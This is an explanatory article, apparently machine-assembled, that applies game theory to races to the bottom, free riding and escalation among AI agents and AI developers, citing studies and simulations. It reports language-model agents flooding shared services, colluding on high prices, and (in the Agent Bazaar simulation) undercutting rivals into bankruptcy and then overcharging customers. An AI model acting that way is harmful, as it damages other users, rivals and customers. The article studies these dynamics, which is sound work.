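# Races to the bottom, free riding and escalation among AI agents

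## Games, equilibria and who the players are

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal set by its principal, a person or an organisation. When agents with different principals meet in one market or draw on one resource, each can do its own job well while the group produces an outcome no principal wanted. In a race to the bottom, rivals lower a price, a standard or a safeguard in turn, because any rival that keeps it in place while the others cut is at a disadvantage. Free riding means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it, or taking from a shared resource without restraint. In escalation, rivals raise force, effort or spending in turn, because whoever holds back falls behind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for analysing all three.

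### A shared service with a request limit

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a deployment that already looks ordinary, in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online service. The service can handle only so many requests at a time. An assistant that sends requests as fast as it can finishes its user's work sooner, but if too many do this, the service throttles everyone and they all slow down. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on a fair rate, and they make decisions too quickly and too often for their users to approve each one. Something similar has already happened with crawlers collecting training data for language models, which have accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline with traffic resembling a deliberate attack.

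The game can be reduced to two players, assistants A and B, who each choose between holding back and flooding the service. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. Here it represents how well the user's job goes, and the theory doesn't require the assistant itself to want or feel anything. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B floods |
|---|---|---|
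| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A floods** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 3 by flooding. If B floods, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by flooding. Flooding gains A one point in either case. An action that is best whatever the others do is called a dominant action. The table is symmetric, so flooding is dominant for B too. Both players therefore flood and get 1 each, the outcome in the bottom right corner.

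That corner is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone (John Nash set out the idea in 1951). A player that switched to holding back would drop from 1 to 0. No other cell is an equilibrium, because either player can move from 2 to 3 by flooding when both hold back, and the player with 0 in each lopsided cell can get 1 by flooding. The equilibrium is Pareto inefficient, which means that another outcome would make at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In this game, both players would do better at 2, 2. A game in which individually advantageous choices lead to a result like this is called a social dilemma.

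This game is the prisoner's dilemma, where holding back is cooperation and flooding is defection. The four payoffs have standard letters: T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the sizes of the gaps don't affect the argument for a single round. Hendrycks (2025), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, tells the original story with two burglars in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the partner serves eight years. If both confess, they serve three years each, and if both stay silent, they serve one year each. As losses, the payoffs are 0 > −1 > −3 > −8, which is the same ordering with mostly larger gaps, and both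 burglars confess.

### Chicken and the stag hunt

Two close relatives come from reshuffling the same four letters.

| Game | Ordering | T − R | P − S | Stable outcomes, without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | positive | positive | both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | positive | negative | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | negative | positive | both cooperate, or both defect |

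The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, names the two differences in the middle columns. T − R is greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S is fear, the gain from defecting when the other player also defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, chicken has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

In chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Two drivers head straight for each other; a driver who swerves loses some pride, but if neither swerves they crash. The shared service becomes a game of chicken when an overload hurts an assistant more than holding back does. The best reply to flooding is then to hold back. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a similar game, in which agents decide independently at every step whether to request one unit of a resource with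 a fixed capacity, and every agent that made a request is penalized when demand exceeds that capacity. If the payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, but with S worth 1 and P worth 0, the stable outcomes have one assistant flooding and the other holding back, and each would rather be the one that floods. There is also an equilibrium in which each floods half the time. Both then flood in one round out of four, and they average 1.5 each, which is less than the 2 they would get from mutual restraint.

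In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is stable and is the best result for both players, but each must trust the other to join in. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. With payoffs of 3 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, a player should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If one assistant floods, the other has less reason to flood in chicken and more reason to flood in the stag hunt. Economists call the players' actions strategic substitutes in chicken and strategic complements in the stag hunt.

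A fairly small change in payoffs can turn one game into another. Hendrycks adds a criminal gang that punishes confession with the equivalent of three extra years. A burglar who confesses while the partner stays silent now faces three years instead of none, and if both confess, each faces six instead of three. The ordering becomes −1 > −3 > −6 > −8, a stag hunt, so mutual silence is now stable. Mutual confession also remains stable, because a burglar who expects the partner to talk still prefers six years to eight. Only a penalty of more than five years would make silence the better choice whatever the partner does.

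A bad group outcome is not always an equilibrium. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had populations of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads and added one sentence to their instructions, warning that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and the pattern held for 100 rounds, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. No agent was gaining at the others' expense, and one that was better at looking after its own user would have switched roads. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent floods the service instead. The two problems look alike because everyone is stuck, but they need different remedies.

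### Agent, principal, developer

The players in the first table are assistants, but the payoffs go to their users. This difference matters when working out who faces the dilemma.

An assistant instructed to finish its user's job as fast as possible is following that instruction when it floods. Two assistants instructed instead to maximise the sum of both users' payoffs would face no dilemma. The sum is 4 when both hold back, 3 when one floods and 2 when both do, so holding back is the dominant action because it adds a point whatever the other assistant does.

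The principals, here the users, face the same dilemma as their assistants. Each user chooses between two instructions, "serve me" and "serve everyone". If both choose "serve everyone", they get 2 each. If only one chooses "serve me", that user gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both choose "serve me", they get 1 each. This is the original matrix with the users as players, and in all four cells every assistant does exactly what its instruction requires. Willis and colleagues also place human oversight at the level of the instruction, because users cannot approve individual requests and control the policy instead. In the experiments, each model writes strategies under either a selfish or a collective instruction, which represents the broad direction a user might give.

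Developers, one level above the principals, train the models and decide what an assistant does by default and which instructions it refuses. A developer whose assistants always hold back sells a product that scores 0 when a rival's assistant defects and scores 3. If customers choose on results, developers face the same four payoffs as their users. Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in the cooperation chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, see this problem even in the easy cases, where a law settles what counts as acceptable conduct. They argue that regulators or the industry would have to attach penalties to any such constraint, so that no provider could gain an advantage for its users by defecting on their behalf. A developer that supplied both assistants could make both hold back, which would give its users 2 each instead of 1.

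*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest. This serves the user well but creates a social dilemma among diners, because if everyone does it, booking systems fill with reservations nobody will use. A developer that blocks the practice protects restaurants but annoys its own customers, who may switch to an assistant that allows it.

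Agents can also be in a social dilemma when their principal is not. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, describe one organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for an online service, refilled daily. Each agent has its own task and no reason to save credits for the others. The credits run out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used few. The organisation is the only principal, so it faces no dilemma and can write quotas into the agents' instructions. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a case in which monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers may have to share a single wireless channel on a hospital ward. This is harder because the hospital wants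 all the data to get through but did not write the software that competes for the channel.

In some of these dilemmas, none of the players is an AI agent. In the model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), the players are AI researchers who can follow or ignore a proposed norm of research. Those who follow it give up part of an endowment, and the group risks harm if too few comply. Hendrycks distinguishes such multi-human dynamics, which include companies cutting corners on safety to stay in a race, from multi-AI dynamics, in which AI systems interact with little human oversight. The math can be the same in both cases, but how language models play is weak evidence of how their makers behave, and vice versa.

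### Where the concern comes from

These problems were studied long before AI agents. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group will often fail to provide something all its members want, because each can enjoy it without contributing. Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) argued that shared resources face a similar problem, because a herdsman who puts one more animal on a common pasture keeps the whole gain but bears only a small share of the damage. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), in large part a reply, documented fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had sustained for a very long time under rules they enforced themselves. Reid and colleagues base their proposed controls for AI agents on the conditions under which this tradition holds that a commons can survive, including monitoring, enforceable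 quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences.

Hendrycks's textbook chapter on collective action problems applies the older theory to AI. Its central claim is that steering each agent is not enough to steer the system, even when the agents are loyal and their operators mean well. One example is a forest in Northern California where the trees average more than 350 feet. Height is useful to a tree only for escaping its neighbours' shade, so if every tree were 200 feet shorter, each would get the same light while using far fewer resources to grow. Because trees have no intentions, the example also shows how little the mechanism depends on intent. Hendrycks doubts that handing a shared resource to AI representatives would help, since they would inherit the incentives that caused the problem.

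Hammond and colleagues, however, point out that AI systems could search a larger space of possible deals than people can, monitor agreements and act as mediators. But Hughes and colleagues observe that social norms and concern for their reputations normally restrain people, and that assistants could give a great many users a powerful way to pursue their own interests without those restraints. The structure of the game does not determine which effect will be stronger.

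The most commonly used taxonomy, by Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In a demonstration by the same group, one model fine-tuned on American driving rules and another fine-tuned on Indian rules had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but are not completely opposed. It is defined broadly as any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Collusion is cooperation that should not happen, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high together.

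Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another, but think conflict and collusion may get worse with capability. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that conflict and collusion follow from the nature of utility-maximising agents, which will drift towards profitable misconduct whatever their safety training. That follows if the agents maximise the payoffs in the matrix. Whether language-model agents do so has to be tested, and in Ezaki and colleagues' study each agent on the crowded road passed up a saving of 69 minutes.

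Races to the bottom, free riding and escalation fall mostly under conflict, and Hammond and colleagues include the depletion of a common resource and a regulatory race to the bottom among their examples. The match is inexact, however. Their definition depends only on the outcome, so it also covers the crowded road, where no agent profited from the choice that hurt the others. Whether a case counts as conflict also depends on whose payoffs are included. Hendrycks describes two shopkeepers who undercut each other until both earn less, and notes that the example leaves out the customers, who get cheaper goods. If the customers are counted, the price war may be the market working as it should, and a truce between the shopkeepers would be collusion.

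## How payoffs tell the three failures apart

A price war, an unfunded shared service and an arms race all leave the players worse off than they could have been, so the outcome alone does not show which failure has occurred. The payoffs help distinguish them because they show whether one agent's action helps or hurts the others, and whether it gives the others a reason to do more or less of the same.

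The flooding game had only two actions, but agents mostly choose amounts, such as a price, a contribution or a bid. Agent i chooses an amount x_i and receives a payoff π_i. The first test is the sign of ∂π_i/∂x_j, the rate at which agent i's payoff changes as agent j raises its action and all other actions stay fixed. This derivative measures an externality, the effect of one agent's action on the payoffs of others.

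The second test is the sign of ∂²π_i/∂x_i∂x_j, which measures how agent i's gain from raising its own action slightly, ∂π_i/∂x_i, changes when agent j raises its action. If the sign is positive, the actions are complements, as in the stag hunt, and agent i's best reply rises with j's action. If it is negative, they are substitutes, as in chicken, and the best reply falls.

In *Prominent classes of strategic form games*, Heifetz (2012) sorts games by the same two questions and points out that the answers are independent, so all four combinations occur. The three failures usually fall into these combinations as follows.

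| Failure | Action that goes up | Effect on the others | Second test | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Holding a high price or standard | Helps | Complements | One cut brings on another |
| Free riding | Contributing to a shared good | Helps | Substitutes, or zero | One agent's giving lets others give less |
| Escalation | Raising force or spending | Harms | Often complements | One increase brings on another |

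When players have only two actions, differences replace the derivatives. *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) splits the effect of switching actions into the private gain to the player who switches and the external gain to everyone else. In the flooding game, an assistant that stops flooding loses 1 and gives the other assistant 2, whatever the other is doing, so the externality is positive. The second test gives zero because the private loss doesn't depend on what the other assistant does. More generally, holding back is a complement when fear (P − S) exceeds greed (T − R) and a substitute when greed is larger. For the two burglars, greed is one year and fear is five, so silence is a complement even though each burglar always does better by confessing. The second test shows which way an incentive shifts, but the shift can be too small to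 change anyone's choice.

### Two sellers and ten buyers

Two selling agents offer the same product, which costs $1 a unit to supply. Ten buying agents each want one unit and take the cheaper offer, splitting evenly if the prices are equal. Prices move in 50-cent steps. If both sellers charge $4, each sells five units and makes a $15 profit.

| Rival's price | Profit from matching it | Profit from undercutting by 50 cents |
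|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $15.00 | $25.00 |
| $3.50 | $12.50 | $20.00 |
| $3.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| $2.50 | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| $2.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $1.50 | $2.50 | $0.00 |

Each cut pays at the time, so the sellers take turns undercutting until one of them reaches $2. At that price, a further cut earns no more than matching the other seller, and the race can stop with each seller earning $5, a third of what they started with. The stopping point depends on the size of the cuts. Undercutting pays as long as the margin over cost is more than twice the size of the cut, so agents that can cut by a cent at a time would go down to $1.02 and earn ten cents each.

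A seller at $3.50 earns $25 if the rival charges $4 and nothing if the rival charges $3, so a seller benefits when its rival charges more. The best reply to $4 is $3.50 and the best reply to $3 is $2.50, so the prices move together. The derivatives don't exist where the prices are equal, because all the buyers switch sellers at once. A smoother market avoids this problem if each seller keeps some loyal customers and sells 10 − 2p_i + p_j units, where p_i is its own price and p_j is the rival's. Profit is then (p_i − 1)(10 − 2p_i + p_j). The first test gives p_i − 1, which is positive when the price is above cost, and the second gives 1.

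The signs are the same as before, so prices are still complements and cuts still spread. But the race is much milder because the best reply is less steep. It is now 3 + p_j/4, so a seller follows only a quarter of any cut. From $5.50, the price that is best for the two together, one seller drops to about $4.38, the other answers with $4.09, and they settle at $4. Each seller's profit falls from $20.25 to $18.

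### Seven agents and a common pot

In another example, seven agents each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. If agent i contributes x_i tokens, its payoff is 20 − x_i + (1.6/7)(x_1 + … + x_7). Each token an agent contributes therefore returns about 0.23 to that agent, a net loss of about 0.77, while the other six together gain about 1.37.

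Each agent ends with 32 tokens if all seven contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If one agent contributes nothing while the other six contribute everything, it ends with about 47 and the six end with about 27 each. An agent that contributes everything while the others contribute nothing ends with less than 5. CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation* describes the same problem among farmers who share irrigation channels.

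The first test gives 0.23, a positive externality. The second gives zero, because an agent loses 0.77 by contributing a token whether the others give everything or nothing. This standard version of the game therefore has no cross effect. One agent's generosity does not lead the others to contribute less, because they had no reason to contribute in the first place.

Substitution appears when each extra token adds less than the last. Suppose a pot of X tokens is worth 2√X to every agent, as might be true of a shared security check whose first few passes catch most of the problems. An extra token then brings its giver about 1/√X, which is less than the token given up once the pot holds more than one. So if any agent gives one token, the other six do best by giving nothing. An extra token is worth about 7/√X to the whole group, which does best with 49 tokens in the pot, seven from each agent.

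Contributions to a shared good can also be complements, meaning that each one makes the next more valuable. This happens when a defence works only once nearly everyone has contributed to it. The group can then get stuck with nobody contributing, as in a stag hunt. Whether contributions are substitutes therefore depends on how the good is produced, and can't be inferred from the term "free riding".

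### A contest for a prize

In the third example, agents spend resources to win a prize worth 100, and each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Agents lose what they spend whether or not they win. If two agents spend x_i and x_j, agent i's expected payoff is 100x_i/(x_i + x_j) − x_i. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives agent i's best reply, 10√x_j − x_j.

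| Rival spends | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

If one agent begins by spending 1, the other responds by spending 9. The first then raises its spending to 21, and the second raises its own to almost 25. They stop at 25 each, which is the Nash equilibrium. Each has an even chance of winning the prize and expects to gain 25. If both had stayed at 1, each would have had the same chance of winning and expected to gain 49. With five agents competing, the equilibrium is 16 each. Together they spend 80 to win 100, and each expects to gain 4.

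A rival's spending always lowers an agent's payoff, so the first test gives a negative sign. The second gives 100(x_i − x_j)/(x_i + x_j)³, which is positive for the agent that spends more and negative for the one that spends less. When its rival spends more, the leader also spends more, while the laggard starts to cut back. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, treat such mixed games as a separate class and include asymmetric contests among the examples. When five agents spend 16 each, every agent faces 64 from the others, well past the peak in the table, so if one spends slightly more, the others want to spend slightly less.

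This contest therefore escalates only up to a built-in limit, which an arms race can lack. If an agent that falls behind loses the square of the gap, its payoff contains the term −(x_j − x_i)², and the second test gives +2 however high spending goes. The agent wants to close the gap at every level of spending, and only the cost of arming holds it back.

### Renaming the action

The signs in the table of three failures depend on which direction counts as "up". Let s be the standard a firm holds and m the highest standard possible. The same choice can be described by the size of the firm's cut, c = m − s. A rival's higher standard helps the firm, so a rival's larger cut harms it, and the externality in the first test changes from positive to negative. The second test, for strategic complements, keeps its sign because it involves both firms' actions, and both are reversed. A race to the bottom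 described in terms of cuts therefore has a negative externality and strategic complements, the same signs as escalation.

The same renaming turns contributing to a pot into withholding from it, and leaving fish in a lake into catching them. It reduces the four combinations to two pairs: races to the bottom pair with escalation, and giving too little pairs with taking too much. Peña and Nöldeke avoid the ambiguity by using "cooperation" only for an action whose external gain is positive. The first sign then identifies which action is cooperative, and only the second sign distinguishes the games.

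Even the second sign depends on naming all the players' actions in the same way. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, shows that swapping one player's labels in a two-player game turns complements into substitutes. In the chicken version of the flooding game, "up" could mean flooding for one assistant and holding back for the other, which would turn the substitutes into complements. With more players, relabelling works only if they divide into two groups, such as buyers and sellers, and each player's actions affect only players in the other group. Three rivals who all affect one another cannot be divided like that, so relabelling cannot convert their game. The second sign is therefore fairly robust for rivals in the same role, who have no reason to describe the same action differently.

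The signs don't separate a race to the bottom from escalation, but the end point might. A price cannot stay below cost for long and a safeguard cannot fall below zero, while spending on force has no comparable ceiling. This is a loose guide, though. The contest above stopped by itself at 25, and ending with no safeguards may be worse than ending with a high level of spending.

Another possible test, whether an agent means to do harm, identifies only some escalations. An attack is meant to damage the other side, unlike a price cut, which is meant to win customers. But two agents that bid against each other for a prize can escalate without wanting to hurt anyone.

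Sunk spending separates the examples better. A seller that loses every buyer in the price war earns zero and can raise its price again the next day. An agent that loses the five-way contest is 16 worse off than if it had never entered, and it can't recover that loss later. A truce stops the damage in both cases, but it restores the old position only in the price war. This distinction isn't sharp either, since a firm that has dismissed its safety staff can't rebuild the team quickly.

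### What human players do

Under strategic complements, a player's best reply to restraint is to show some restraint too, just as its best reply to a price cut is to cut. If a seller raises its price above the equilibrium, its rival does best to raise its own price too, but by less. Under strategic substitutes, the best reply to restraint is to take advantage of it. This suggests that players should find it easier to cooperate under complements.

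In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) tested the idea with 110 students at Tilburg University. Each student played 30 paid rounds with the same partner, and in each round both players chose a number from 0 to 28. The Nash equilibrium was for both to choose 14, which gave each player 27.71 points. The joint optimum was for both to choose 25.5, which gave each 41.94. A player who exploited a fully cooperative partner could get 60.14. These values were the same under complements and substitutes, but the best reply to a partner's choice of 25.5 was 17.4 under complements and 10.6 under substitutes. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention prices or quantities.

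Potters and Suetens scored cooperation as 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the joint optimum. Average cooperation was 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. They also ran a mirror image of each game, relabelling every choice as its distance from 28, which made the externality negative and moved the joint optimum to 2.5. This made no significant difference, as expected if the externality's sign depends mostly on how the choices are labelled.

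Of the 55 pairs, 22 reached stable full cooperation, 11 in each condition. They took 14 rounds on average under substitutes and 7 under complements. Most of the overall gap came from the other 33 pairs, whose average score was 0.20 under complements and −0.08 under substitutes. The substitutes score is slightly worse than the equilibrium.

The players also tended to follow each other under substitutes, contrary to theory. When one player changed its number, the partner tended to move in the same direction in the next round, by about 0.14 for every point, compared with 0.31 under complements. Potters and Suetens attribute this to reciprocity, meaning that some people answer kindness with kindness regardless of the payoffs. So if a deployment's logs show agents copying each other's cuts, the agents may be in a game of complements, or they may just be reciprocating.

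The advantage of complements disappeared in an experiment where games had no fixed end. *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* (Mermer, Müller and Suetens, 2016) used the same payoffs with 160 students, but each game had a 90% chance of continuing to another round, and every student played at least 20 games with changing partners. The average choices were almost identical, 18.70 under complements and 19.09 under substitutes. In the last ten games, fully cooperative choices were more common under substitutes, at around 40%, than under complements, at around 25%.

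Mermer and colleagues explain this by the risk of going first. A player who cooperates fully while the partner exploits it gets 10.71 points under substitutes but only 5.89 under complements. The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), reports that cooperation is higher under substitutes in the first rounds, but that this lead then disappears because players are more inclined to follow a partner's cooperative moves under complements. The second sign is therefore useful for predicting how restraint spreads after one player shows it, but a poor guide to whether any player will show it first.

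### The race among AI developers

Competition between AI developers is a hard case for this scheme because it looks like both a race to the bottom and an escalation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the race to the bottom. A company speeds up by spending less on safety, security and impact evaluation. Its rivals can expect to fall behind unless they cut too, and the cuts may continue until winning is barely worth it even for the winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an earlier model by Armstrong and others (2016) with the same mechanism. In that model, the firm with the highest score wins, and its probability of then avoiding disaster equals its level of safety.

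The same race is an escalation in terms of capability, because each company adds research effort in response to the others. When a developer with a fixed amount of computing power moves some of it from safety to capability research, a single decision reduces one and increases the other. As in the earlier renaming argument, the question of which failure is the real one then has no answer.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) breaks the race down differently. Each lab in the model chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research, with safety effort held fixed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each lab neglects most of the danger that its speed creates for the others, which has the structure of free riding. Arriving earlier also raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, so the labs compete in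 a contest much like the one for 100 points.

Gan measures the pressure as the smallest reduction in danger for which a lab would accept a month of delay. With N labs, this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)w, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and w is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. For three labs, the threshold is 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the neglected danger for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interest, the threshold would be 0.25%.

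In Gan's scenario, three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under the common rule. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates, and the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs do this much research because they are in a contest and because each counts only a third of the danger from its own research. Without the contest, research would fall to 0.33% of computing power. If each lab counted all the danger, it would fall to 3.1%. Neither force alone keeps research near 50%, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger. It would be a mistake to look for one dominant failure here, since the contest explains 91% of the extra risk if it is removed first but 39% if it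 is removed second. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figures are 69% and 20%.

The second test does not give a stable answer either. Potters and Suetens list arms races among games of complements and patent races among games of substitutes, and the developer race resembles both. In Gan's model with N labs, if one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow too when the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up when it is less. For two labs the threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows too. For three it is 3, which is exactly the ratio of prize to kept value in the baseline, and for five it is 15. A large change can have a different effect from a small one. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

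In other models, the level of danger determines which game the firms are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that advance their capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When disaster risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk, only mutual restraint is. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk relative to their profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, which makes restraint a strategic complement.

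*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause, and finds four regions. In the first both race, in the second both pause, and in the third either outcome is stable, so the result depends on trust. In the fourth the leading state pauses while the trailing state races, because the trailing state sees a small chance to overtake and does not fear a loss of control enough to stop. Which region applies depends on the cost of losing control, the advantage of winning, the gap between the states, and how uncertain they are about what it takes to build the technology. Governments and companies disagree about all four of these factors, so two rivals may reasonably think they are playing different games.

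*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in a stylised race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds of a participant choosing the unsafe option were roughly 1.8 times as high after their opponent had done so.

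They also took more risks when behind than when ahead, whereas the trailing player in the contest for 100 does best to spend less when the leader spends more. The effect of position was less robust than that of the opponent's last move. Both results come from exploratory analysis, done after the data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. The spread of unsafe choices fits a game of complements, though reciprocity would produce much the same pattern.

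Separating safeguards from speed still matters for choosing a remedy, even when one decision affects both. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord addresses safeguards but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

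Gan's calculations suggest that if every lab raises its safety effort from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs will respond to the reduced danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on that research, it would fall to about 4%.

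## Races to the bottom: undercutting on price, quality and honesty

A common limit like the one in Gan's model removes the reward for outpacing rivals. Most competition has no such limit, and it can become a race to the bottom under four conditions. First, buyers, voters or other judges compare the rivals and can switch between them. Second, a rival can win them over by cutting something, such as a price, a safety check or a standard of accuracy. Third, the cut harms the rival only later, or harms other people instead, so the harm doesn't deter the rival now. Fourth, nobody enforces a minimum price or standard.

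The expression "race to the bottom" comes from American company law. In 1890 New Jersey began offering companies low fees and permissive rules, and Delaware tried to copy the law to attract them. Company founders could register in either state, shareholders elsewhere suffered much of the harm from weak rules, and no national standard limited the competition. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described this competition in a 1933 opinion. Written standards do not always prevent such a race. The economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that developing countries compete for investment more by enforcing their labour laws loosely than by rewriting them.

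### When undercutting is a failure

Price cuts often do no harm. The two sellers in the earlier example still made a profit at $2, and their customers paid half as much as before. In most markets, a lower price also lets more people buy.

By contrast, a seller that prices below cost loses money on every sale and can continue only until its cash runs out. Buyers gain in the meantime, but they may lose later if only one or two sellers survive.

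Undercutting is also a failure when outsiders bear the cost. Suppose a seller saves $1 a unit by dropping a security check and lowers its price by 60 cents, while the missing check costs other people $3 a unit on average. The buyer gains 60 cents, the seller gains 40 cents and the outsiders lose $3, a net loss of $2. Once rivals drop the check too, competition pushes the price down by the remaining 40 cents. Sellers then make the same profit per unit as they did at the start, buyers are $1 better off and outsiders are still $3 worse off. No seller can restore the check alone without charging $1 more than its rivals. The net loss is also $2 if buyers bear the $3 later and didn't know about it when they bought.

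### Five firms and a crash

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which firms could undercut each other into bankruptcy. Five firms run by the same language model sold one type of good for 365 simulated days. Each day, every firm set a price and decided how much stock to buy at a unit cost of 1. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each looked at a few random firms and bought from the cheapest. A firm started with 500 in cash, paid 2 a day in overhead, and left the market for good if its cash fell below zero.

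In the baseline market, each customer compared three firms, and no firm had instructions to hold its price. Each model had three runs, so each bankruptcy rate is a share of 15 firms.

| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Firms bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 of 15 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 of 15 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 of 15 | 1.94 |

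The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below unit cost. Most went bankrupt, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times the unit cost. The GPT firms followed a similar pattern. This hurt the firms and, after a period of low prices, their customers too, so it can't be excused as ordinary competition.

The Claude firms faced the same rules and settled on a steady price of nearly twice the unit cost, so the market's structure allowed a price crash but didn't make one inevitable. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found no general tendency to undercut. When only language-model agents competed, prices ranged from near the monopoly level down to the one-shot Nash equilibrium, depending on the agents' setup. A steady price well above cost is also a problem, because it is what a cartel would aim for.

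Some features of the simulation make bankruptcy easy. If the five firms share the customers equally, each makes about six sales a day and must charge about 1.33 to cover its overhead, so a firm can lose money well before its price reaches 1. Under the profit formula, each firm also loses 5% of its cash every day. A firm that bought and sold nothing would go bankrupt after about 51 days, compared with 250 without this deduction, so firms have little time to wait for a price war to end. Firms can also fail by buying more stock than they sell, and the bankruptcy rate doesn't separate these failures from those caused by low prices. With only three runs per setting, small differences between rates mean little.

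### What the customers could see

Karten and colleagues also varied how many firms each customer compared. Their introduction blames worse outcomes on firms seeing more of their competitors' prices, but the experiment changed what customers saw, which is a change in demand. If all five firms have stock and charge different prices, the purchasing rule divides the customers like this:

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
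|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Firms have no reason to undercut each other if each customer looks at only one firm, because a price cut wins no customers. But when customers compare all five firms, the cheapest takes the whole market, even if its price is only a cent lower.

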